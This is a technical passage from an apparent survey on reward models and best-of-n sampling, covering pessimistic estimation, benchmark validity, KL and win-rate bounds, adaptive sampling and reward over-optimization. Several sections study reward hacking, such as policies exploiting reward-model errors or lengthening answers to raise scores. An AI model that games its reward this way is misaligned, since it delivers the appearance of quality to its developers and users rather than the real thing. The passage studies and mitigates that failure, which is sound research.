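Even when people choose exactly as Bradley–Terry describes, a policy that maximises the fitted reward may do badly, because it favours responses whose scores are too high. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in θ shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. However, their measure of error weights each direction in feature space by how well the comparisons cover it, so the fitted reward can remain far from the truth in directions that the data rarely cover.

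They construct a problem with four actions in which always taking the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose A, the worst of four responses, appears in only one comparison, against C, and wins despite having only a 12 per cent chance. The likelihood is highest when A's reward is as large as the model allows, so the policy always chooses A. Even thousands more comparisons among B, C and D would not correct this.

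Their remedy is a pessimistic algorithm. It considers every value of θ that is statistically compatible with the comparisons, scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of them, and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the linear case, this amounts to subtracting a penalty that grows as the data become sparser. A's one lucky win is compatible with a very low reward, so the pessimistic policy avoids A. In the same four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover what a good policy would do, but not every possible response. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, the penalty must measure uncertainty relative to a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. Otherwise, uncertainty about the undetermined constant can make the penalty arbitrarily large.

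These results assume linear rewards and known features, and the algorithm can't be applied directly to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT has a similar effect to pessimism, which is reasonable but less rigorous than the theorem. The penalty discourages responses that the reference model rarely produces, while pessimism discourages responses with few comparisons. The two match only if the compared responses came from something like the reference model. Without enough of either the penalty or pessimism, training can over-optimize, so that the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

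### Replacing Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often one response beats another, as long as it scores the better response higher, a property they call order consistency. Their alternative splits each comparison into two separate examples, labels the preferred response a winner and the other a loser, and trains any standard classifier to predict the label of a single response. The classifier's logit (the logarithm of the response's predicted odds of winning) then serves as the reward.

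This method does not account for the quality of the opponent, so a narrow loss to an excellent response counts the same as a loss to a poor one. The differences average out if opponents are drawn at random. In the four-response example, D wins 85 per cent of the time against a random opponent, C 63, B 37 and A 15. The logits of these win rates are 1.77, 0.52, −0.52 and −1.77, which preserve the order of the responses but not their equal spacing.

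To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experimental configurations. They sampled responses from Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, from Llama 3 8B, and from a fine-tuned version of each, using Anthropic's prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing open-source reward model simulated the annotator, with noise added to make 5 to 38 per cent of its labels wrong. They trained their own reward models on fixed embeddings, using small networks or, for one classifier, decision trees. For each test prompt, the trained reward model selected the best of 500 responses, and they measured the improvement using the simulated annotator's noise-free score.

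The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and their performance dropped less as labels became noisier. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. At an intermediate noise level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Since human annotators often disagree far more than 10 per cent of the time, these results favour plain classification. But the noise came from a formula, the annotator had one consistent set of preferences, and large networks trained end to end may behave differently.

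The test also suited the theory, since best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. The KL-penalized objective also uses the gaps between them. Squaring the example's rewards to 0, 1, 4 and 9 leaves the order unchanged, but at β = 1 the optimal policy then produces D 98.5 per cent of the time instead of 43. A developer who trains a policy on a classifier's logits therefore relies on their spacing, which the argument from order consistency doesn't support. Other researchers have generalised Bradley–Terry instead of dropping it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, treats the reward as a probability distribution and recovers Bradley–Terry as a special case.

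### Testing reward models on sets of responses

Early benchmarks for reward models, such as the original RewardBench, consisted of pairs with one good and one bad response, so guessing scored 50 per cent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) moved to one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70 per cent are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In one area, the prompts include constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks which response complies. Another area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and its benchmark score is higher if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

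Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest overall score Malik and colleagues report is 84.1 per cent, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that scored only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions. Researchers still use RewardBench 2. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, uses it alongside several older benchmarks.

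Newer benchmarks test harder judgements. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) takes four responses to each question in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers, and rewrites the question so that one style fits best. All the responses may be good, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising general quality. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored 78.4 per cent on RewardBench 2, chose correctly in 70 per cent of pairs but in only 49 per cent of sets of four. If its three comparisons within each set were independent, it would choose correctly in 34 per cent of sets. Its errors evidently cluster in particular sets, so pairwise accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a model picks from a set. Language models wrote the responses and the tailored questions, and people checked a fifth of the items, so some of the shortfall may come from questionable labels.

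*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) applies the idea to long research reports and also tests whether models can rank all the reports. One 7-billion-parameter classifier picked the best of four reports 52 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and ranked all four correctly 24 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for guessing.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict results?

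A reward model's benchmark score predicts fairly well how good its choices will be in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other tasks. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship for code and mathematics. Malik and colleagues deliberately generated the responses with a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation may be lower for a strong language model on easy tasks.

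Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The model scored 54.1 on average before PPO, and a version trained directly on preferences scored 60.3. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below show averages over different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
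| Nine built on Tulu models, with training prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on a different set of prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified very bad reward models, but above a score of about 50 it barely predicted which would train the best policy. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same base model, so a different fine-tuning history was enough to cause the problem. The gap between benchmark scores and PPO results persisted with a weaker KL penalty, and other benchmarks had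 the same limitation. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

It is less clear why lineage matters so much. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did, but only slightly. Part of the explanation may be that a benchmark tests reward models on fixed responses from many models, whereas PPO keeps generating new responses and moves towards those that score well.

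Accuracy also doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gave A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would be perfectly accurate, but at β = 1 the optimal policy would produce D only 10.2 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that training is affected by both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of the scores it gives to the policy's own responses.

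Other experiments also show that reward models that are good at selecting responses do not always work well in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a standard Bradley–Terry model and two variants performed about equally in best-of-n sampling, as judged by a larger reward model. Under PPO, the two variants soon deteriorated because the policy exploited their errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in the same training recipe and found that RewardBench scores were a useful but unreliable guide. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. Response length was much more stable with the largest.

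For preferences that differ from person to person, even the link with best-of-n is weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO between its scores and later performance, where 1 is a perfect match. Both are higher than the correlations for the two older benchmarks it tested. However, all the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison ranked only six reward models. With so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

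## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. For each prompt, a program draws n independent responses from the reference model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the reference model's weights, but the returned responses follow a new distribution, which one can compare with the KL-regularized optimum just like a trained policy.

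### The distribution of the winner

Suppose no two responses to a prompt have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the cases in which all n draws score lower than y leaves the probability that y itself wins:

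π_n(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

In the four-response example, the cumulative probabilities from A to D are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Their fourth powers are 0.03, 0.24, 0.66 and 1. The differences between successive values give the best-of-4 policy, which returns A with probability 0.03, B with 0.21, C with 0.42 and D with 0.34. The average reward rises from 1.00 to 2.08.

Coverage limits best-of-n, which can only choose among responses drawn from the reference model. The chance that a response appears in n draws is at most n times its reference probability, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely. If the reference model gave D a probability of 0.001, best-of-4 would return it at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

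### Divergence and win rate

Researchers usually describe a best-of-n policy by its KL divergence from the reference model and its win rate. The win rate is the probability that the policy's response beats a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting as half a win. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that both measures have simple formulas if the rewards vary continuously.

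The derivation replaces each response's reward with its percentile u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below u with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

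KL = E[ log( n·u^(n−1) ) ] = log n + (n−1)·E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n

The last step holds because log u has mean −1/n under the density n·u^(n−1). The win rate compares the best of n draws from the reference model with one more draw from the same model. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the best-of-n policy wins with probability n/(n+1).

Several papers from 2020 onwards quoted the first formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and that n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate. A real response has a positive probability, so it covers a range of percentiles instead of a single point. In the example, D covers 0.9 to 1. The derivation treats draws at 0.91 and 0.99 as different outcomes although both are D, and merging outcomes cannot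 increase a KL divergence. Merging also turns some wins into ties, which lowers the win rate.

The table shows the true values and the bounds for the four-response example.

| n | Probability of D | Mean reward | KL (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n | Win rate | n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
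| 16 | 0.81 | 2.81 | 1.68 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.29 | 3.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The true divergence can't exceed 2.30 nats, its value for a policy that always answers D, while the formula keeps growing with n. The win rate can't exceed 0.95, because the reference model also answers D one time in ten, which produces a tie. Beirami and colleagues use a simpler case with two equally likely responses, where the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats) and the win rate never exceeds 0.75.

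The formulas are accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the divergence is within 2n(n−1)δ of its bound and the win rate is within (n−1)δ/2 of its formula. For n = 100 and δ = one in a million, the divergence is within 0.02 nats of its bound of 3.6. Long, open-ended answers easily meet this condition, but short factual answers may not. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the divergence formula was already well above the true value at about 20 draws from Gemma 9B. Once n is large enough that the best response is expected to appear many times, the gap grows like the logarithm of that expected number.

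They also propose an estimator that uses the returned response's probability under the reference model, p. Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^n. The response therefore becomes at most [1 − (1−p)^n]/p times as likely as under the reference model, and the average logarithm of this ratio is another upper bound on the divergence. This bound works well for common responses but is too high by up to 1 nat for rare ones, so the estimator combines it with the original formula. The estimator followed the true divergence closely in their tests. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials suggest that its average never falls below the true value, but this is still a conjecture.

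Studies that used the old formula to plot win rate or reward against distance from the reference model overstated that distance for best-of-n, so its true trade-off is at least as good as they reported.

### How close it comes to the optimum

The KL-regularized optimum at β = 1 has the same average reward as best-of-4, 2.08, but a lower divergence, 0.54 nats compared with 0.59. It therefore scores higher on the objective, 1.55 compared with 1.49. Best-of-4 returns A, the worst response, less often than the optimum does (3 per cent of the time compared with 9 per cent), but it also returns D less often (34 per cent compared with 43 per cent).

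If the aim is to win comparisons, best-of-n is even closer to the best possible policy. Gui and colleagues derive the policy with the highest win rate at each level of divergence. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(c·u), where u is the response's percentile and the constant c sets how far the policy moves. Best-of-n multiplies it by n·u^(n−1) instead. Their win rates differ most at n = 2, by less than one percentage point. This result assumes continuous rewards, but the gap is also small in the four-response example, where best-of-4 wins 78.3 per cent of comparisons and the highest possible win rate at the same divergence is 78.5 per cent.

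Win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner is. If the four rewards were 0, 1, 4 and 9, best-of-4 would make the same choices, because their order is unchanged, and earn 4.97 on average, while the best policy with the same divergence would earn 5.57. With the original rewards, the averages are 2.08 and 2.13. Best-of-n is a good substitute for the optimal policy when only the order of the scores is meaningful, but it can earn much less when a few responses are worth far more than the rest. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, consider win rate the more realistic criterion because developers train and test reward models on comparisons. Their argument is reasonable for models trained on preferences, but weaker for rewards with a meaningful scale, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

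Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n approaches the optimal policy for average reward as responses grow longer. They let the policy diverge from the reference model by δ nats per token and set n = exp(mδ) for responses of m tokens. As m grows, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy, divided by m, goes to zero. The proof requires each token to be independent of the ones before it and the reward to be a sum of separate token scores. Neither condition holds for real language models and reward models.

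The required n also grows exponentially with response length. At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response needs about 150 draws. At 0.1 nats per token, it needs about 5 × 10^21. The theorem explains why best-of-n does well for modest departures from the reference model, but large departures require too many draws to be practical. Yang and colleagues also ran numerical tests with randomly chosen distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes. For every n up to 1,000, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimum under the same divergence limit.

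### Sampling from the optimum itself

An older method, rejection sampling, draws from the KL-regularized optimum exactly and also needs no training. The program draws one response at a time from the reference model and accepts it with probability

exp( (r(x,y) − r_max) / β )

where r_max is the highest reward any response could get. After a rejection, it draws again. The chance of drawing y and accepting it is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which is the formula for π*, so accepted responses follow π*.

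With β = 1 and a maximum reward of 3, the acceptance probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. The program accepts 23 per cent of its draws, so it needs 4.3 draws on average, about the same as best-of-4. However, the number varies from query to query and has no upper limit. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, a paper on image and molecule generators, that β is often small in practice, which makes acceptances rare. At β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 1 below the maximum has a 1 in 22,000 chance of acceptance.

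The program also needs a value for r_max, and a neural reward model usually has no obvious maximum. If the value is too high, the distribution is still correct, but each unit above the true maximum multiplies the expected number of draws by exp(1/β). If it is too low, the program accepts with probability 1 every response whose reward exceeds it, so a higher reward among those responses no longer makes acceptance more likely.

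Best-of-n avoids both problems because it ranks a fixed number of draws, but it optimizes a different reward. Anil and colleagues show that keeping the highest-scoring samples from a batch is equivalent to solving the KL-regularized problem with a transformed reward. For best-of-n with continuous rewards, the density is proportional to u^(n−1), which equals exp((n−1)·log u). Best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum for a reward of log u, with 1/(n−1) in place of β. This reward falls steeply near the bottom of the ranking and is almost flat near the top, so best-of-4 avoids A well but returns D less often than π* does.

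*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a compromise between the two methods. The program draws n responses but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). If the draws are A, B, B and C and λ = 1, it returns C 53 per cent of the time. As λ goes to zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with λ fixed, its divergence from the KL-regularized optimum with β = λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

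Soft best-of-n still needs n generations per query, but a developer can increase n without pushing the policy ever further from the reference model. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the policy's divergence from the reference model never exceeds that of the optimum it approximates. With λ = 1 in the four-response example, the divergence is at most 0.54 nats for any n, while that of ordinary best-of-n approaches 2.30 nats as n grows.

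### The cost of n responses

Best-of-16 with 500-token answers generates 8,000 tokens for every answer a user sees, and the reward model has to process all of them. This extra computation recurs with every query, whereas a trained policy generates only one answer. Developers can move the computation into training by teaching a model to imitate the highest-scoring answers. But best-of-n needs no access to the model's weights, and developers can change the reward model or n at any time.

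The benefit of each extra response falls quickly. Going from one response to four raises the win rate from 50 to at most 80 per cent, and going from 16 to 64 raises it from about 94 to 98. How fast the average score grows depends on how common very high scores are. If their frequency falls exponentially as scores rise, each doubling of n adds the same amount, so the average score grows with log n. If scores follow a normal distribution, it grows somewhat more slowly. The best response then averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean at n = 4, 1.77 at n = 16 and 2.34 at n = 64.

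Problems with checkable answers show a similar pattern. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites Brown and colleagues' finding that the share of problems solved by at least one sample grows roughly in proportion to log n in several domains. That share is the accuracy of a perfect verifier. A reward model may fail to pick the correct sample, and a larger n gives it more chances to overrate a bad one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the selected response's score keeps rising with n while its accuracy peaks and then falls, so developers can't choose n from the scores alone.

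Drawing the responses in parallel saves time but not computation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why larger batches can still take longer: some responses may have to wait if the server is full, the user has to wait for the longest response in the batch, and processing more sequences together can slow the generation of every token.

### Dropping weak candidates early

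Best-of-n sampling can use fewer tokens by abandoning responses that start badly. In the two-token version of the example, every response that opens with v beats every response that opens with u. A best-of-4 program could draw four opening tokens and finish only the responses that begin with v, or all four if none does. It would generate 6.2 tokens on average instead of 8, and the response it returned would always have the same reward as if it had finished all four.

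Longer responses are harder to judge from their openings, and a reward model trained on complete responses may score partial ones inaccurately. Methods differ mainly in how they judge partial responses. Speculative Rejection uses their scores to estimate final rewards and drops those with the lowest estimates. ST-BoN uses no reward model and keeps the response whose early internal activations are most similar to those of the others.

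Stopping most responses early could save many tokens. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) tests a method that starts 64 responses, compares which neurons are active after 32 tokens, and finishes only one. For 2,000-token answers, this would require about 4,000 tokens instead of 128,000. The paper reports performance competitive with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. The tasks were mathematics, reasoning and coding, and early activations may be less useful for predicting which of two chat responses a person would prefer.

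A program can also apply best-of-n to one block of text at a time, sampling several continuations and keeping the most promising before moving on to the next block. Mudgal and colleagues introduced this blockwise method, and Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an n one tenth as large. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, it requires a value function.

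### Choosing n for each prompt

A fixed n wastes responses when an early draw is already excellent. The alternative is to keep drawing until a response reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of the reference model's responses reach it, this takes 1/w draws on average. Beirami and colleagues show that the resulting policy has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a divergence of log(1/w). For the same win rate, a threshold takes fewer draws on average than best-of-n but produces a larger divergence. To win 80 per cent of comparisons, w must be 0.4, which takes 2.5 draws on average and gives a divergence of 0.92 nats, compared with 4 draws and 0.64 nats for best-of-n.

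The right threshold depends on the cost of a draw. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat the decision as a case of the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes containing random prizes and finally keeps the best one. The optimal rule is to stop once the best reward so far reaches the level τ at which the expected gain from another draw equals its cost c:

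E[ max(r − τ, 0) ] = c

If each draw reduces the total reward by 0.2 in the four-response example, τ is 1.67. The program stops at the first C or D, after 3.3 draws on average. Its mean reward is 2.33 before the deductions for draws and 1.67 after them. The best fixed choice, n = 4, yields 1.28 after deductions.

This calculation assumes a known reward distribution for each prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the upper half of the distribution from the responses drawn so far, and set a high stopping threshold while the estimate is uncertain. They tested the method on 200 prompts from two preference datasets, using four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. At moderate to strict quality targets, it needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer responses than best-of-n for the same quality, with larger reductions at stricter targets. Their quality measure treats all rewards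 above the prompt's estimated 99th percentile as equal, which favours a method that stops once it has a good enough response.

The method also draws responses one at a time, which is slower than generating them in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches, and use the rewards from the first to decide whether to draw a second and how large to make it. They simulated this rule using many of the same prompts and models, and measured quality by percentile. The rule matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10.1 per cent fewer generations. With exact knowledge of each prompt's reward distribution, the saving would have been 25.0 per cent using two batches and 48.75 per cent drawing one response at a time. Estimating the distribution from a small first batch therefore loses more than half of what two batches could save.

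*Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) presents a method that sets a separate sample budget for each prompt. Its savings were also modest. With Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-1.5B on two mathematics benchmarks, the method used an average of 6.85 to 7.88 samples per problem, 1 to 14 per cent fewer than a fixed budget of eight.

A second batch is often not worth drawing when waiting time counts. Jacobson and colleagues also ran simulations in which one second of delay counted as much as ten generations. If a batch took the same time regardless of its size, their two-batch rule reduced the weighted total of generations and delay by only 0.5 per cent, because best-of-40 could draw all its responses in a single wait. If half of a typical batch's delay depended on its size, the saving was 2.6 per cent. It reached 28.2 per cent when delay was fully proportional to batch size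 and a second counted as much as 100 generations. Most of that saving came from measuring how long the first batch took and skipping the second when the server was slow; a version that ignored this information saved 9.9 per cent. The simulations assumed that delays varied widely and that the first batch's delay perfectly predicted the second's, so savings on a real server could well be smaller.

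## Best-of-n when the reward model is wrong

The best-of-n calculations so far assumed that the reward model's scores are correct. When they are not, best-of-n favours responses whose scores are too high, as does any policy that maximises a fitted reward. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates the item's value.

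Suppose the reference model in the four-response example also produces a fifth response, E, one time in a thousand, and produces A slightly less often. E has a true reward of 0, the same as A, but the reward model gives it a score of 10. The other four scores are correct. Best-of-n then returns E whenever E is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

| n | Chance of drawing and returning E | Mean score | Mean true reward |
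|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.11 | 2.07 |
| 34 | 3.3% | 3.21 | 2.87 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 3.43 | 2.81 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 7.43 | 1.10 |

The true reward peaks at n = 34 while the reward model's score keeps rising, which is called over-optimization. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because the reward model ranks only about one in 800 random pairs of the reference model's responses in the wrong order.

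Many errors are less harmful. If each score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in true reward. The true reward of best-of-16 is 1.25 standard deviations above average, instead of 1.77 with a perfect reward model, and it keeps growing with n. The true reward falls only if the errors are especially large among the highest-scoring responses. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and then overrate answers much longer than any in the data.

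### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which were reserved for testing. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed.

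With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning (PPO): d(α − β·log d)

The coefficients differ between the two methods, and β here is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly over-optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses its whole gain at 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Its formula can't be right very close to the initial policy, where the slope is infinite.

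Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

With a larger reward model, the policy could move further before its gold score declined, because β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same ones did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

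The gold model makes mistakes too. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a confused description of a tornado, which the proxy scored highest but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves therefore don't show over-optimization that exploits errors shared by the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curves also don't capture the gap between labels and what people actually want.

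They found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain is roughly

σ·√( 2·min{K, log(pM)} )

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula also implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

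To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The data therefore show that returns diminish sharply, but do little to establish the exact formula, since √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well.

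In the theory, the gain from best-of-n levels off instead of falling. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response with no evidence in its favour gets an average score. Real reward models do not reliably do this, and best-of-n exploits their confident scores for unfamiliar responses.

### Coverage and the right number of draws

The best n depends on how accurate the reward model is and how often the reference model produces good responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define both quantities for a single prompt. They measure the reward model's error by its average squared error on the reference model's responses:

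ε² = E_{y∼π_ref}[ (score − true reward)² ]

Coverage is the same average ratio C as in the earlier bound on learning from comparisons, written out here for a target policy π*:

C = E_{y∼π*}[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

A low C means good coverage. In the example with E, ε² is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1, and C is still 10 for a policy that always answers D. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall from the target policy smaller than about √(C·ε²), however much compute it uses.

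For best-of-n, they bound the shortfall, apart from constant factors, by

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

where R is the maximum reward. The first term is the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as the target policy's responses, and it falls as n grows. The second is the cost of the reward model's errors. Because best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely, the average squared error of the returned response is at most n·ε², and its average error is at most the square root of that. For a given ε², the most harmful arrangement concentrates all the error on a response just common enough to turn up in n draws, as E does at n = 1,000.

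With the best choice of n, the bound on best-of-n's shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-n can't improve on this rate. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the shortfall of an ideal method can also fall by a factor of 1,000, but the best guarantee for best-of-n improves only by a factor of 100.

Best-of-n does much better under a stricter coverage condition, which replaces the average ratio in C with the largest ratio for any response, C∞. If C∞ is small, setting n to about C∞·log(R/ε) gives a shortfall of about √(C∞·ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. For the policy that always answers D, C∞ is also 10, and the formula gives n = 35. The true best value is 34, but the agreement is partly luck, because the theory determines n only up to a constant factor. In general C∞ is larger than C. For the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1 in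 the original four-response example, C is 2.4 and C∞ is 4.3, and for long texts the gap can be very large.

A developer usually knows neither ε nor C, and both vary from prompt to prompt, so an n that is right for one prompt may be far too large for another.

### Selecting pessimistically

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses separate settings for the number of draws and for how much to trust the reward model. It aims to sample from

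π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·max{ (score − λ)/β, 0 }

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ have no chance, and above λ the weight grows in proportion to the score. The program works in two steps:

1. It draws n responses from the reference model and finds the λ for which the average of max{(score − λ)/β, 0} over these draws is 1.
2. It goes through a set of n draws one at a time and accepts each with probability max{(score − λ)/(R − λ), 0}. It returns the first response it accepts, or one extra draw if it accepts none.

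This distribution maximizes the average score minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference model. This divergence equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's own coverage coefficient. The average error of the scores under any policy is at most √(C·ε²), so penalizing a large C limits the harm the errors can do. The rule is pessimistic in a similar sense to Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, because it avoids putting much probability on responses that the reference model rarely produces.

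The theoretically recommended β is about √(ε²/C), which is 0.1 in the example with E. The rule then returns D 92 per cent of the time and E 8 per cent, for a mean true reward of 2.76. Once n is large enough to approximate the distribution well, further draws don't change these figures. Best-of-34 does slightly better, at 2.87, but best-of-1,000 falls to 1.10. A KL penalty works much worse here because it weights responses by exp(score/β). The mean true reward of the KL-regularized optimum is at most 1.44 for any β.

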